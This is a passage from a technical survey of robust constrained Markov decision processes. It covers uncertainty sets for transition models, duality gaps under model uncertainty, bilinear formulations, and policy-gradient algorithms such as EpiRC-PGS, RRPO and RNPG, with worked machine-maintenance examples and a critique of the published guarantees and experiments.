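In the three-action example with independent Gaussian errors, 5% risk and $k=0.01$, the best policy plays A 7% of the time, B 84% and C 9%, and earns a reward of 2.21. Measuring the listed costs perfectly would remove the second term and raise the best reward to 2.55. Without the reserve for unlisted harms, the best reward would be 4.28 even with the measurement errors. To earn much more than 2.55, the designer needs evidence for a smaller $k$, which more measurements of the listed costs cannot provide.

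## When the transition probabilities are uncertain too

A factory owner who doesn't know how fast the machine wears out needs a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models instead of cost functions. In the most studied version of this problem, the agent maximises its reward under the worst model in the set and must keep its cost within budget under the worst model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)\,r(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le D.$$

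Here $\rho^{\pi}_{P}$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. Because it depends on the model, the designer can't use a single occupancy measure as the variable in a linear program.

If each cost is also uncertain within its own interval, the designer can still set every cost to its upper limit, leaving only the transitions uncertain.

### Sets of transition models

An uncertainty set usually surrounds a nominal model $\bar P$ estimated from data. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists several common shapes for the set of next-state probabilities of one state-action pair. The designer can give each probability an interval, impose general linear inequalities, or limit the $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute differences) from the nominal probabilities. A Wasserstein set also accounts for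 the distance between states, so confusing two similar states counts as a small error.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, use $L_1$ sets and derive their width from data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ observed transitions from a pair, the limit on the $L_1$ distance for joint confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\alpha}}.$$

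For a machine with seven states, two actions and 100 observations of each pair, the 95% limit on the $L_1$ distance is 0.46. Total variation distance is half the $L_1$ distance, so up to 23% of the probability may be in the wrong place. Reducing this to 1% takes about 52,000 observations of each pair. The number of observations needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states because of the term $2^S$, unlike the number needed for the measured-cost intervals.

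Most work also assumes that the set is rectangular. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, an imagined opponent chooses the next-state probabilities separately for each state-action pair. In an $s$-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for each state, but the designer can link the errors of different actions in the same state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, connects the first kind with turn-based games and the second with games in which the players move simultaneously. With an $s$-rectangular set, the opponent commits to the probabilities for all actions before the agent randomly picks one, so randomising can protect the agent.

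Rectangularity makes it possible to compute the worst case one state at a time. For a fixed policy and an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the worst expected cost from state $s$ onward satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

and each maximum is a small problem of its own. Without a budget, the agent can even find its best policy this way, by an adapted form of dynamic programming.

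The disadvantage of a rectangular set is extra caution. Suppose a single unknown, the quality of the lubricant, determines how fast the machine wears at every age. A rectangular set that allows for good and bad lubricant at each age also contains a model in which the lubricant is bad when the machine is new and good when it is old. The guarantee then covers models the owner knows are impossible.

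The model that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for cost. Russel and colleagues point out that the two are coupled, since the agent faces only one true model. Both guarantees still hold, but the worst reward and the worst cost may never occur together. They suggest using one model for both, chosen according to whether the reward or the constraint matters more. This simplifies the calculation but removes the worst-case guarantee for whichever matters less.

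### Turning a wrong model into a wrong cost

For a fixed policy, a change in the transition probabilities has the same effect on expected cost as a change in the cost function. Let $V_P(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward under the true model $P$, without the factor $1-\gamma$. It satisfies

$$V_P(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_P(s')\Big].$$

Now write $P$ as $\bar P+(P-\bar P)$ and count the second part as cost:

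$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-\bar P(s'|s,a)\big)V_P(s').$$

With this cost, the equation for $V_P$ is the ordinary value equation for the nominal model, so the policy has the same expected cost under $\bar P$ with cost $\tilde c$ as under $P$ with cost $c$. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) rewrites worst-case rewards in the same way.

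Let $\delta$ now stand for the largest total variation distance between the true and nominal probabilities at any pair, and suppose costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$. The values $V_P$ then lie between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving at most $\delta$ of the probability from one state to another changes the average of $V_P$ by at most $\delta$ times that range, so

$$|\tilde c(s,a)-c(s,a)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\,c_{\max}.$$

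An interval of this half-width around every cost covers all the models within distance $\delta$. The robust problem becomes an ordinary CMDP again, so a linear program can solve it and strong duality holds. But with $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the half-width is 0.99, almost the whole range of possible costs. No policy can then meet a budget below 0.99, even if its nominal cost is zero.

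Part of this is slack in the conversion. Imagine running the policy in both models side by side, with the two runs making the same transition whenever the probabilities allow it. They separate with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, and only then can their costs differ, by at most $c_{\max}$ per step. The discounted share of time after the separation is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta},$$

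so the expected cost can rise by at most this share of $c_{\max}$. The table compares the two bounds for $\delta=0.01$ and $c_{\max}=1$.

| Discount factor | Half-width of the cost interval | Largest possible rise in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.909 |

The number in the last column is the smallest that works for every problem. Suppose a machine never breaks in the nominal model, but in the true one it breaks with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays broken at a cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, its expected cost is 0.497 instead of zero. Over a long horizon, a small error in the transitions has a large effect on expected cost because the chance of a permanent breakdown grows with each step.

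If a broken machine worked again after one step, the same error would raise the expected cost by only about 0.01. The correction in the formula for $\tilde c$ is small wherever the possible next states have similar values. A designer could use this to choose narrower intervals, but the values depend on the policy, which the designer has not chosen yet. A fixed set of costs can therefore cover an uncertain model only if it is wide enough for every policy.

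*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) converts model error into cost differently. The aim is to limit the probability of ever reaching an error state. Each state-action pair gets a cost equal to the highest probability, over all models in the set, of entering an error state at the next step. The total cost must then stay within the limit on every path the process could take, not just on average. The largest total on any path is at least the true probability of an error, so a policy that meets this requirement keeps that probability within the limit under every model.

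This can be very cautious, because it ignores how likely a path is. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of entering a room where the next step fails half the time. The probability of an error is 5%, but the total along the path through the room is 50%. A risky step that the agent could repeat indefinitely makes the total infinite, however small the risk. Dimitrova and colleagues also assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions, so their set can't represent a breakdown that is impossible in one model and unlikely in another.

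### Why occupancy measures no longer mix

When the transitions are known, the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The set of possible $\rho$ is therefore convex, which the linear program and the proof of strong duality both require. When the transitions are uncertain, the stationary policy that reproduces the average can differ between transition models.

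A small problem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences. It has two states and two actions, and can describe a machine that is either producing or in service. While the machine is producing, it earns 1 per step, and the owner chooses whether to call for service. A call succeeds with probability $m$, and the machine then spends one step in service, earning nothing, before returning to production. The owner knows only that $m$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5, and the machine starts in production.

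Suppose the machine must spend at least 1/18 of its discounted time in service, whatever $m$ is. This is a budget of 17/18 on time in production, so reward and cost are the same quantity, but their worst models are at opposite ends of the range of $m$. A high $m$ is worst for reward, because the machine spends more time in service, and a low $m$ is worst for the constraint.

If the owner calls with probability $b$ at each production step, the machine is in production for a share $2/(2+bm)$ of the time and in service for the rest. The table shows what several policies guarantee over the whole range of $m$.

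| Policy | Guaranteed share in service | Guaranteed share in production |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 1 |
| Always call | 0.111 | 0.727 |
| Call with probability 8/17 at each step | 0.056 | 0.850 |
| Choose "never" or "always" by a fair coin at the start | 0.056 | 0.864 |
| With probability 5/9, call until serviced once; otherwise never call | 0.056 | 0.881 |

The third policy is the best stationary one, because calling any less often would violate the constraint at $m=0.25$. The fourth earns more with the same guarantee of service. To reproduce its shares, a stationary policy would need to call with probability 0.471 if $m$ is 0.25 and 0.421 if $m$ is 0.75. Since the owner doesn't know $m$, the stationary policy has to use 0.471, and the machine spends more time in service than necessary if $m$ is high.

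### The duality gap

In this problem, replacing the constraint with a term in the objective gives a different answer from enforcing it. The term adds $\lambda$ to the owner's earnings for each unit of guaranteed service above 1/18 and subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit below. At $\lambda=27/11$, "never call" and "always call" tie for the highest total, 0.864. No other $\lambda$ gives a lower maximum, so 0.864 is the value of the Lagrangian dual. The best stationary policy that meets the constraint earns 0.850, so strong duality fails, with a gap of 0.014.

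Unlike in the three-action example, randomising between the tied actions at each step doesn't help here, because at this price a stationary mixture of the two has a lower total than either action alone. The gap disappears if $m$ is known.

Ma and colleagues present this as the first proof that strong duality can fail for robust CMDPs. Their general formulas are correct, but their reported gap of 21/22 is not. They set the service requirement to 1, on a scale without the factor $1-\gamma$, but no stationary policy can guarantee more than 2/9 on that scale, so the constrained problem has no solution. With the requirement used above, which is 1/9 on their scale, the problem is feasible and strong duality still fails, but the gap is much smaller.

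### Drawing a policy once per episode

Zhang and colleagues recover strong duality by allowing the agent to draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. They define the worst-case value of the draw as the average of the worst-case values of the individual policies. Both reward and constraint are then linear in the probabilities of the draw, so strong duality holds as long as some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). In the machine example, the fair coin between "never" and "always" reaches the dual value of 0.864. (The Lagrangian that Zhang and colleagues print subtracts the constraint term, although their constraint is a minimum, which calls for adding it.)

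Averaging the policies' separate worst cases assumes the opponent sees which policy was drawn from the mixture before choosing a model. If one true model applies to every episode, the actual guarantee is at least as good, because the mixture's worst average cost over the models is at most the average of the policies' worst costs, and its worst average reward is at least the average of their worst rewards.

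The same inequalities give strong duality for the class of all policies with memory, again under Slater's condition. An agent with memory can draw one of two policies at the start and remember which one it drew, so the class contains every such mixture. The duality gap in Ma and colleagues' problem therefore comes from the restriction to stationary policies. Memory also has uses beyond recording the initial draw. The last policy in the table stops calling once the machine has been serviced, so a high $m$ reduces its production less, and it guarantees 0.881.

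Ma and colleagues object that choosing a deterministic policy at random changes the classical problem, in which the agent may randomise at every step. The change doesn't matter when the transitions are known, because a stationary policy can match any such random choice, but when they are uncertain, the designer has to decide which kind of policy suits the application.

A random draw at the start suits a fleet of machines or a long series of short episodes, where only the average matters. About half the machines would never be serviced, and the owner would call for service on the others at every opportunity. The owner of a single machine that runs for years would face a 50% chance of never having it serviced. A stationary policy treats every machine alike and needs no memory, but gives up some reward. It is still random, which can be hard to defend. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical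 treatment, where a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

The best policy remains hard to compute even after strong duality is recovered. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the agent still has to maximise a combination of worst-case reward and worst-case constraint value, and the worst-case transition model may differ between the two. Ordinary dynamic programming would use an update that chooses the best action in each state from a single set of future values. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, no such update can both be linear in the policy's action probabilities and converge to the correct combined value for every policy.

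Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty for R-contamination sets, in which the next state comes from the nominal model with probability $1-\beta$ and the opponent chooses it with probability $\beta$. They assume that there is a fail state that the process can never leave and that adds nothing to the reward or to the quantity the constraint requires. The opponent then always chooses the fail state, so the reward and the constraint have the same worst model. This is equivalent to keeping the nominal model and replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\beta)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.01$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ falls from 100 steps to about 50.

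This works because their constraint sets a minimum, and failing makes that minimum harder to reach. It doesn't carry over directly to a budget on a non-negative cost, because a fail state with no cost would be the best outcome for staying within the budget. The opponent would therefore choose some other state to raise the cost.

According to an erratum to *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, which considers stationary policies, later work by Kitamura and colleagues proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even if they are $(s,a)$-rectangular.

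### Bilinear programs

A designer can still write some of these problems exactly and give them to a general-purpose solver. Varagapriya and colleagues did this for rank-1 errors, where the errors in every row of the transition matrix are multiples of one common pattern. One example is when only the transitions out of a single state have errors. For a fixed policy, the expected cost is then a ratio of two linear functions of the error, like the production share $2/(2+bm)$ above, and a change of variables turns the search for the worst error into a linear program. But the policy is also unknown, and its action probabilities multiply other unknowns, so the whole problem is bilinear.

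Their paper gives an example where a policy that depends on the time step does better than the best stationary one. It also gives conditions under which uncertainty in a single parameter leaves the optimal stationary policy unchanged.

Varagapriya later removed the rank-1 restriction. Her sets are $s$-rectangular, with linear and second-order cone constraints on the errors in each state. She multiplies each state's errors, and the bounds on them, by the share of time that the policy spends in that state, which removes the matrix inverse from the problem. For a fixed policy, the worst model is then the solution of a second-order cone program. The change of variables requires every state to have a positive share, which holds if the process can start in any state.

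The dual of that program replaces the opponent's maximum with a minimum, which the designer can combine with the search for a policy. The dual variables include a value for each state, and the policy's action probabilities multiply these values. In an ordinary CMDP, using the occupancy measure as the unknown avoids such products. Here the objective and the budget may have different worst-case models and therefore different occupancy measures. Requiring both measures to come from the same policy reintroduces the products.

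Varagapriya tested the method on the machine replacement problem with seven states, a discount factor of 0.6 and a limit of 170 on the opportunity cost. Most of the transition probabilities could vary within intervals whose width depends on a scale $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.01$, a transition with a nominal probability of zero could have a probability of up to 1%. A few transitions had wider intervals because their recorded probabilities looked implausible. For example, in the data, a machine with minor repairs usually returned to its best state without further repair.

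With only interval limits and linear constraints, the solver found the exact optimum for $\sigma$ up to 0.07. The worst-case working cost rose from 92.7 at $\sigma=0.01$ to 137.5 at $\sigma=0.07$. At $\sigma=0.3$, no stationary policy could meet the budget. With a tight limit added on the combined size of the errors in each state, the optimal policy at $\sigma=0.01$ randomised in two states. When the model is known, a single budget requires randomising in at most one state.

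That additional limit shrinks the uncertainty set, but it often made the problem harder to solve. At $\sigma=0.05$ and with the tightest limit, after four hours the solver had shown only that the optimal cost was between 73.8 and 90.4. Larger machines were harder still. With 25 states and a two-hour time limit, the gap between the bounds was as large as 88% of the upper bound, and it was below 10% in only one unfinished instance. The policies behind the upper bounds meet the robust budget, so the owner can use them safely but may pay much more than necessary.

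## Algorithms for worst-case budgets and how they perform

Exact solvers can fail to finish even on problems with seven states, so work on larger problems mostly uses policy gradient methods, which start from any policy and improve it in many small steps.

In this section, total costs leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, as the papers on these methods do. A cost of 1 per step then adds up to $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the worst-case total cost of a stationary policy $\pi$. If $P$ is the worst transition model for that policy, then

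$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi(a|s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\rho^{\pi}_{P}(s)\,Q^{\pi}_{P}(s,a),$$

where $\rho^\pi_P(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$ and $Q^\pi_P(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A gradient method shifts probability towards actions with low $Q$. If several models tie for worst, each has its own gradient, and any weighted average of these gradients is called a subgradient. A method may step along any of them.

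### Putting a price on the worst case

The first algorithms, published in 2020 by Russel and colleagues and by Mankowitz and colleagues, take gradient steps on the worst-case reward minus $\lambda$ times the worst-case cost, and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training.

Ma and colleagues recount an objection that Wang and colleagues raised in 2022 to an early method of this kind by Russel and Petrik. The method took the standard policy gradient and replaced the nominal values with worst-case ones, which ignores how the worst model depends on the policy. The resulting steps don't follow the gradient of the worst-case value, so the method has no convergence guarantee. For a correct step, both $Q$ and the shares of time $\rho$ in the formula above must come from the worst model for the current policy, so combining worst-case values with visits counted in the nominal model is not enough.

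Even with correct gradients, adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier can give the wrong answer because of the duality gap. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* found another problem that can arise even with the right multiplier. The reward and the cost may have different worst-case models, and their gradients can then cancel at a policy that is far from optimal.

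The proof uses a small problem with two transition models and two actions, in which the objective is also a cost. Whether the agent always takes action 1 or always takes action 2, the first model gives the higher objective cost and the second gives the higher constraint cost. An agent that always takes action 2 could lower its objective cost by taking action 1 slightly more often, but this would raise its constraint cost in the other model by the same amount. The sum of the two costs therefore has zero slope at this policy and the method stops, although always taking action 1 would give a lower sum. A slight change to the problem makes this policy a strict local minimum, and the method then returns to it from nearby policies.

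For every discount factor, there is a problem with such a local minimum whose total is at least $3\gamma H/16$ above the lowest possible total. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 18.6, where a cost of 1 per step adds up to 100. The multiplier in the example can be the one that solves the dual problem, so better tuning of $\lambda$ does not help. With known transitions, the conflict can't occur, because the objective and the constraint weighted by $\lambda$ add up to a single cost function in a single model.

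### Bisecting on the objective

The same paper proposes to avoid the sum altogether. Let $J_0$ be the worst-case objective cost and $J_1,\dots,J_N$ the worst-case costs with budgets $D_1,\dots,D_N$. The designer picks a target $y$ for the objective and asks whether some policy can meet the target and all the budgets together:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\big\{J_0(\pi)-y,\ J_1(\pi)-D_1,\ \dots,\ J_N(\pi)-D_N\big\}\ \le\ 0\ ?$$

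The optimal value is the lowest target $y$ for which the answer is yes. This is the epigraph form of the problem. As $y$ increases, the answer can change only once, from no to yes, so the designer can find the optimal value by bisection.

In the three-action example, with an extra cost of 0.4 on one unknown action and a budget of 0.5, the best reward is 3.14. Rewards lie between 0 and 5, so the search first tries 2.5, which some policy can reach within the budget. It then tries 3.75, which no policy can reach, and then 3.125, which one can. After ten halvings, the range is 0.005 wide.

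To answer each question, the algorithm, called EpiRC-PGS, finds the requirement that the current policy misses by the most and takes one gradient step on that requirement alone:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_t-\alpha\,\nabla J_{n}(\pi_t)\big),\qquad n=\text{the requirement with the largest overrun}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection turns the result back into valid probabilities. The original proof guaranteed a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective and within $\varepsilon$ of every budget after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. That guarantee no longer stands, because the proof assumed that the inner problem has no local minima.

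Other papers criticise the bisection instead. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, write that binary search works only if the worst-case values are estimated perfectly, since one wrong answer discards the half of the range that contains the solution. This is too strong. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ of the truth and every inner problem is solved to within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, then $K$ rounds of bisection end with an error of at most

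$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+2^{-K}H.$$

A wrong answer is possible only when the target is nearly achievable, and then it does little harm. The criticism does apply to estimates that are occasionally far off, as estimates from a neural network may be.

The experiments tested EpiRC-PGS on randomly generated problems with five budgets each and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In the three settings, the uncertainty set contained five random transition models, all models within a given KL divergence of a nominal one (separately for each state-action pair), or a single known model. EpiRC-PGS quickly found low-cost policies that met all the budgets in every setting. The Lagrangian method failed to find a permitted policy with the KL set, and averaging the policies it had produced failed with the five random models. These results show that the Lagrangian method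 can fail outside specially built examples, but they don't establish that EpiRC-PGS always succeeds.

### Working on one requirement at a time

Several methods from 2025 still update the policy for one requirement at a time, but without the multiplier or the bisection. Ma and colleagues' Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) adapts CRPO, a method for constrained problems without model uncertainty. CRPO improves the reward only while no constraint is violated, and otherwise reduces the violation of one constraint. RRPO does the same with worst-case values, which it gets from an existing evaluation method.

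Ma and colleagues prove that RRPO converges to an approximately optimal permitted policy under regularity conditions. If the uncertainty set is small enough, the number of iterations matches the best known lower bound for constrained problems without uncertainty. Ganguly and colleagues, however, argue that a robust version of CRPO may have no finite-time guarantee, even with finitely many states. The two claims are compatible if Ma and colleagues' guarantee depends on their conditions on the uncertainty set.

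Ganguly and colleagues combine all the requirements in one function:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_n\big(J_n(\pi)-D_n+\xi\big)\Big\}.$$

The number $\xi\ge0$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which is often written with the same symbol. A large $\lambda$ makes the objective term small, so the maximum is an overrun whenever a budget is clearly violated. Once the policy is within its budgets, the maximum is the objective term.

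The case where $\xi=0$ and each step costs between 0 and 1 shows why this nearly solves the original problem. The best permitted policy $\pi^*$ has no overrun, so its value in the combined problem is $J_0(\pi^*)/\lambda$, which is at most $H/\lambda$. The policy that minimises the combined function can't have a higher value than $\pi^*$, so its objective cost is no higher than that of $\pi^*$ and it exceeds each budget by at most $H/\lambda$. The designer can make this overrun as small as desired by increasing $\lambda$.

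Their algorithm, Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), finds the largest term, computes $Q$ for that term under its worst model, and updates the policy in every state by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}.$$

This is the exact solution of a small problem that balances lowering the cost against KL divergence from the current policy. Actions with a high cost become less likely, but none reaches zero probability.

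Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with a known margin $\xi>0$, about $\varepsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ updates give a policy that meets every budget and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective. Without a margin, about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates are enough, but the policy may exceed the budgets by up to $\varepsilon$.

### What the fast guarantee assumes

The first of these results requires the optimal policy itself to stay below every budget by at least $\xi$. Slater's condition, which the duality results use, requires this only of some policy. The stronger assumption usually means that the budgets don't affect the solution. If the optimal policy is strictly below every budget, every small change to it is also permitted and none lowers the objective, so the policy is a local minimum even without the budgets. With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set and a process that can start in any state, every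 local minimum of the worst-case objective is global. The policy is then also optimal without budgets, and ordinary robust dynamic programming would have found it.

The proof gives a more useful guarantee if the designer lowers every budget by $\xi$ and compares RNPG's answer with the best policy for the lowered budgets. The argument works unchanged with this policy in place of the optimal one, so RNPG's answer meets the original budgets and its objective is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than this policy's. However, the margin can lower the reward used for comparison. In the three-action example with a known cost and a budget of 0.35, a margin of 0.05 lowers that reward from 4 to 3.

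Both results also limit the uncertainty set. Ganguly and colleagues assume that there is some $\beta<1$ with

$$\gamma\,p(s'|s,a)\le\beta\,\bar p(s'|s,a)$$

for every model $p$ in the set, where $\bar p$ is the nominal model. They explain this as a requirement that every transition that is possible in some model is possible in the nominal one. The formula is much stricter. At $\gamma=0.99$, no probability may exceed its nominal value by more than about 1%, so a transition with nominal probability 0.10 can have a probability of at most 0.101. At $\gamma=0.9$, the allowance is about 11%. They did not enforce this condition in their experiments, and they take the good results as a sign that it may matter less in practice.

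Finally, Ganguly and colleagues assume that a single policy minimises the combined function from every starting state, although a budget can make this impossible. They leave relaxing the last two assumptions to future work.

In *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025) apply the combined function to long-run average costs. Without discounting, the usual iteration for computing worst-case values is not guaranteed to converge, so they use a different measure of distance between value functions, under which it converges. Their method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part estimates the values and another adjusts the policy. Its guarantee covers contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets.

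It also requires that the process can get from any state to any other under every policy and every model. This rules out machines that may break down permanently, yet small errors in the transitions do the most damage when breakdowns are permanent.

The table compares the guarantees stated in the papers. Estimating a worst-case value to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for common uncertainty sets, which accounts for the difference between RNPG's two columns.

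| Method | Policy updates | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiRC-PGS | $\varepsilon^{-4}$, times a logarithm | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Within $\varepsilon$ of objective and budgets; proof withdrawn |
| RRPO | – | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Approximately optimal and permitted |
| RNPG, with margin | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Within budget |
| RNPG, no margin | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Over budget by at most $\varepsilon$ |
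| Average-cost method, with margin | – | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Within $\varepsilon$ of objective and budgets |
| Average-cost method, no margin | – | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Within $\varepsilon$ of objective and budgets |

Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 16 at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and by 64 at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

### Local minima in the worst case itself

Updating the policy for one requirement at a time avoids adding conflicting gradients, but the conflict can return when two models tie for worst. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example that has one cost, no budget and two models. Subgradient dominance means that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the slope at that policy. When it holds, any policy with zero slope is optimal, so a gradient method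 can't get stuck at a suboptimal one.

Their example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a costly state that charges 1 per visit. The discount factor is 0.9. The process starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1. In the first model:

- Action $a$ leads from either ordinary state to state 1.
- Action $b$ keeps the agent in state 2, but from state 1 it leads through the costly state to state 2.

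The second model is the same as the first, but with states 1 and 2 swapped. An agent that always takes $a$ settles in one state and incurs a cost only if it starts in the costly one, so its cost is 0.1 in both models. An agent that always takes $b$ may have to pass through the costly state once, and its cost is 0.505 in both models.

Suppose the second agent tries $a$ one time in a hundred in state 1. In the first model this lowers the cost slightly, because it delays the costly visit. In the second model, $b$ keeps the agent in state 1, while $a$ sends it to state 2, from which $b$ leads back through the costly state. The worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to 0.577. Trying $a$ in state 2 has the same effect with the models reversed. If the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ with equal probability in both states, the cost is 1.94. The agent would have to pass through such policies to reach "always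 $a$", and no small change to "always $b$" lowers the worst-case cost.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that a projected subgradient method started at "always $b$" never moves any action probability by more than three times its step size. If this cost had a budget of 0.3, the method would fail to find a permitted policy, although one exists.

The convergence proof for EpiRC-PGS fails at such a tie because it assumes that if the gradient is nonzero for every worst-case model, every average of those gradients is nonzero too. But slopes of $-1$ and $+1$ average to zero. An erratum states that the paper's main guarantee is incorrect. Kitamura and colleagues also find that an earlier proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), for robust MDPs without budgets, mistakenly bounds a non-negative quantity from above by a non-positive one.

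Both proofs were presented as covering uncertainty sets of any shape. In problems without budgets, gradient methods still have a guarantee for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, because the same model is then the worst case from every state. It is not known whether they have one for $s$-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming solves those problems.

Budgets make the problem hard even when the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, because a different model can be worst for each cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy meets a list of worst-case budgets. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. The theorems for RRPO and RNPG can hold only because their conditions exclude the hard cases.

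With a single budget and an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, however, deciding whether a permitted policy exists is easy, because dynamic programming finds the lowest worst-case cost. For these sets, the proof that near-optimal policies are also hard to find covers only fairly small tolerances, up to about 0.49 at $\gamma=0.99$, when costs can reach 100. For an arbitrary finite list of transition models, it covers tolerances up to 48.5, so even a crude approximation is hard.

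Penalising the opponent for moving away from the nominal model can make the worst model unique for each cost. This restores the guarantee for problems without budgets, but not for those with budgets, because the objective and a constraint can still tie while having different worst models.

### Results on small simulated tasks

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS and with RPPG, a version of their method with projected steps. The table gives results for four small tasks with $\gamma=0.99$.

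| Task | Size | Limit | $C_{KL}$ | Methods that kept to the limit | Seconds, RNPG | Seconds, EpiRC-PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 6 states, 2 actions | Cost at most 42 | 0.1 | RNPG | 49 | 229 |
| Random MDP | 15 states, 20 actions | Utility at least 90 | 0.05 | All three | 78 | 316 |
| Frozen lake | 4 × 4 grid, 4 actions | Cost at most 55 | 0.02 | All three | 160 | 561 |
| Garbage collection | 4 × 4 grid, 4 actions | Cost at most 60 | 0.02 | RNPG, RPPG | 177 | 400 |

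In the river task, a swimmer earns the most at the far bank, where the danger is also greatest. EpiRC-PGS earned the highest reward but went far over budget, and RPPG went slightly over. RNPG earned less but stayed just within budget. On the random MDP and the frozen lake, all three methods stayed within budget, and RNPG earned the most.

RNPG used $\lambda=50$ throughout. By the argument above, the best policy for the combined function could exceed a budget by as much as $100/50=2$, which is about 5% of the river task's limit. RNPG stayed within the limit in the experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

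The comparison with EpiRC-PGS is less clear than it looks in the table. Each method had 1,000 policy updates, but EpiRC-PGS had to split them among ten targets, 100 each, with a small step size, so its failures may be partly due to inner problems it hadn't finished solving. Its longer running time is also hard to attribute to the bisection alone, since the number of updates was the same and the time per update must therefore have differed too.

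The size of the uncertainty set is also unclear. The published algorithm uses $C_{KL}=0.1$ as a temperature, although it appears to be a limit on KL divergence. The algorithm computes the worst model by weighting each next state's nominal probability by $e^{V(s')/C_{KL}}$, where $V(s')$ is the expected future cost. With $C_{KL}=0.1$, increasing a state's future cost by 1 multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the experiments ran the algorithm as printed, the opponent could often choose the worst possible next state almost with certainty, and a smaller $C_{KL}$ made the opponent stronger, whereas a smaller limit on KL divergence would make it weaker.

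These comparisons, like those with EpiRC-PGS on random problems, are all between robust methods. They show which algorithm handles a worst-case budget better, but not whether a policy planned for the nominal model would have exceeded that budget. Ma and colleagues also tested a non-robust baseline, the original CRPO, on a grid world and on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They report that RRPO remained safe under model uncertainty, while CRPO could violate the constraints in the worst case.

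Ganguly and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart. Only their method met the constraint at test time, and it earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO. None of the guarantees above covers this setting.

### When only the cost is uncertain

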